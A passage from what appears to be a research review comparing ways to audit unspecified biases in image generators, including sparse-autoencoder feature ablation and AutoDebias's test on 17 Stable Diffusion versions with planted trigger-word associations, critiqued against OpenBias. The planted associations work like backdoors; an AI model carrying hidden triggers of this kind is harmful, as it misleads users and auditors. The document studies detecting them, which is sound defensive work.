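Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal numbers as a long list of mostly inactive features, could support another kind of search. Two earlier projects described by He and colleagues trained them on the internal numbers of diffusion models and changed pictures by adjusting single features. An auditor could look for active features that the caption doesn't call for, set each one to zero, and generate the picture again with the same seed. If this removes the chopsticks from a picture of noodles, the feature helps to produce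 chopsticks.

This would have an advantage over clustering, because a feature that is active for almost every caption, such as one for half-full wine glasses, would stand out in a list of active features.

But so far this is more a proposal than a tested way to find unspecified biases. He and colleagues don't use their features to search for biases. Korada and colleagues mention a method by Shi and colleagues (2025) that finds and adjusts bias features at the level of single neurons, but it needs labelled data and a choice of demographic categories.

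Switching off a feature may also change more than one thing. When He and colleagues edited faces to look younger, apparent age changed only 1.8 times as much as other attributes did on average. If the chopsticks vanish along with the bowl and the table, an auditor can't tell which of them the feature represents.

### A test with planted biases

Nobody knows how many natural biases a search has missed, but researchers can count the misses when they have planted the biases themselves. For *AutoDebias*, Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) trained 17 altered versions of Stable Diffusion, each with a hidden association. In one, prompts that combined "president" and "writing" produced a bald man with a red tie.

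Their own detector gives pictures to a vision-language model, which lists attributes that appear unusually often. They compared it with OpenBias and report these detection rates, using the version of their detector that sees ten pictures at a time:

| Planted bias | AutoDebias | OpenBias |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, race and age | 98.7% | 46.6% |
| Headwear | 96.2% | 15.6% |
| Hairstyles | 93.3% | no result |
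| Facial features | 73.0% | no result |
| Accessories | 97.1% | no result |
| Reported average | 91.6% | 31.1% |

The averages aren't comparable because OpenBias's covers only two categories. AutoDebias averages 97.5% on those two, so the gap is larger when both are compared on the same categories.

However, a competitor ran this comparison, on a test that suits its own method. People first selected pictures that clearly showed the planted feature, so the detector didn't have to discover which prompts trigger it. Cai and colleagues also tried different sets of pictures and kept the strongest result. One Gemini model did the detecting and another judged whether it had succeeded, so they may share errors.

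The planted biases were also unusually strong, appearing in almost 90% of pictures on average. The method reports an attribute only if its share exceeds the expected share by more than 60 percentage points. If a generator put 40% of Japanese dishes on square plates when 8% would be normal, the difference would be 32 points and the method would not report it. OpenBias was built to find natural biases of this kind, so its poor result here is weak evidence of how well it works in ordinary use.

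### The missing comparison

We can't say whether clustering internal vectors finds more biases than the other methods, because none of the studies described here compares them on the same planted biases. Krishnakumar and colleagues planted one bias in a classifier but didn't test any other search method. Cai and colleagues planted 17 in an image generator but didn't include a clustering method.

Generators with deliberately planted biases, like those of Cai and colleagues, would allow a direct test of these searches. Researchers would plant both weak and strong biases and give each search the same captions. Some captions would contain the trigger words, but none would mention the planted feature. Researchers would also run the clustering audit on the unaltered generator, because a cluster of trigger captions that appears only with the altered one can't come from their wording alone. They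 would then count the planted biases each search finds and its false alarms.

Until someone runs such a test, the methods can be compared only by what they require, what they can overlook and how researchers have checked their findings:

| Search | What it needs | What it can miss | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering captions by H-space vectors | Internal numbers, captions, a language model to name clusters | Biases that affect nearly every picture; biases the captions don't trigger | A few pictures with cluster averages added |
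| Mapping scans with t-SNE | A trained autoencoder, scans, facts such as place and sex | Differences the autoencoder doesn't keep | Averaged scans, new classifiers, another type of scan |
| Clustering names | Word vectors, a list of names | Biases that names don't reveal | Random rotations, crowd workers |
| Clustering generated portraits | Prompts that name gender and ethnicity, an image encoder | Attributes outside the chosen ones | Employment statistics |
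| Clustering a classifier's inputs | Internal numbers, labelled images | Associations that don't reduce accuracy | One planted bias, Grad-CAM |
| Proposing biases with a language model | Captions, a language model, a vision model | Biases the language model doesn't propose | Fixed-list methods, human judgement |
| Mining prompts | A language model, CLIP | Variety the language model doesn't imagine; details CLIP overlooks | 1,200 human answers, employment statistics |
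| Counting unrequested objects | Prompts, a captioning model, a classifier | Colours; objects missing from the descriptions | Generators with planted biases |
| Switching off sparse features | Internal numbers, a trained sparse autoencoder, names for the features | Biases spread over many features | Edited pictures, but no open search for biases |
| Listing frequent attributes in pictures | Suspect prompts, a vision-language model | Weak biases; prompts nobody suspects | 17 planted biases |
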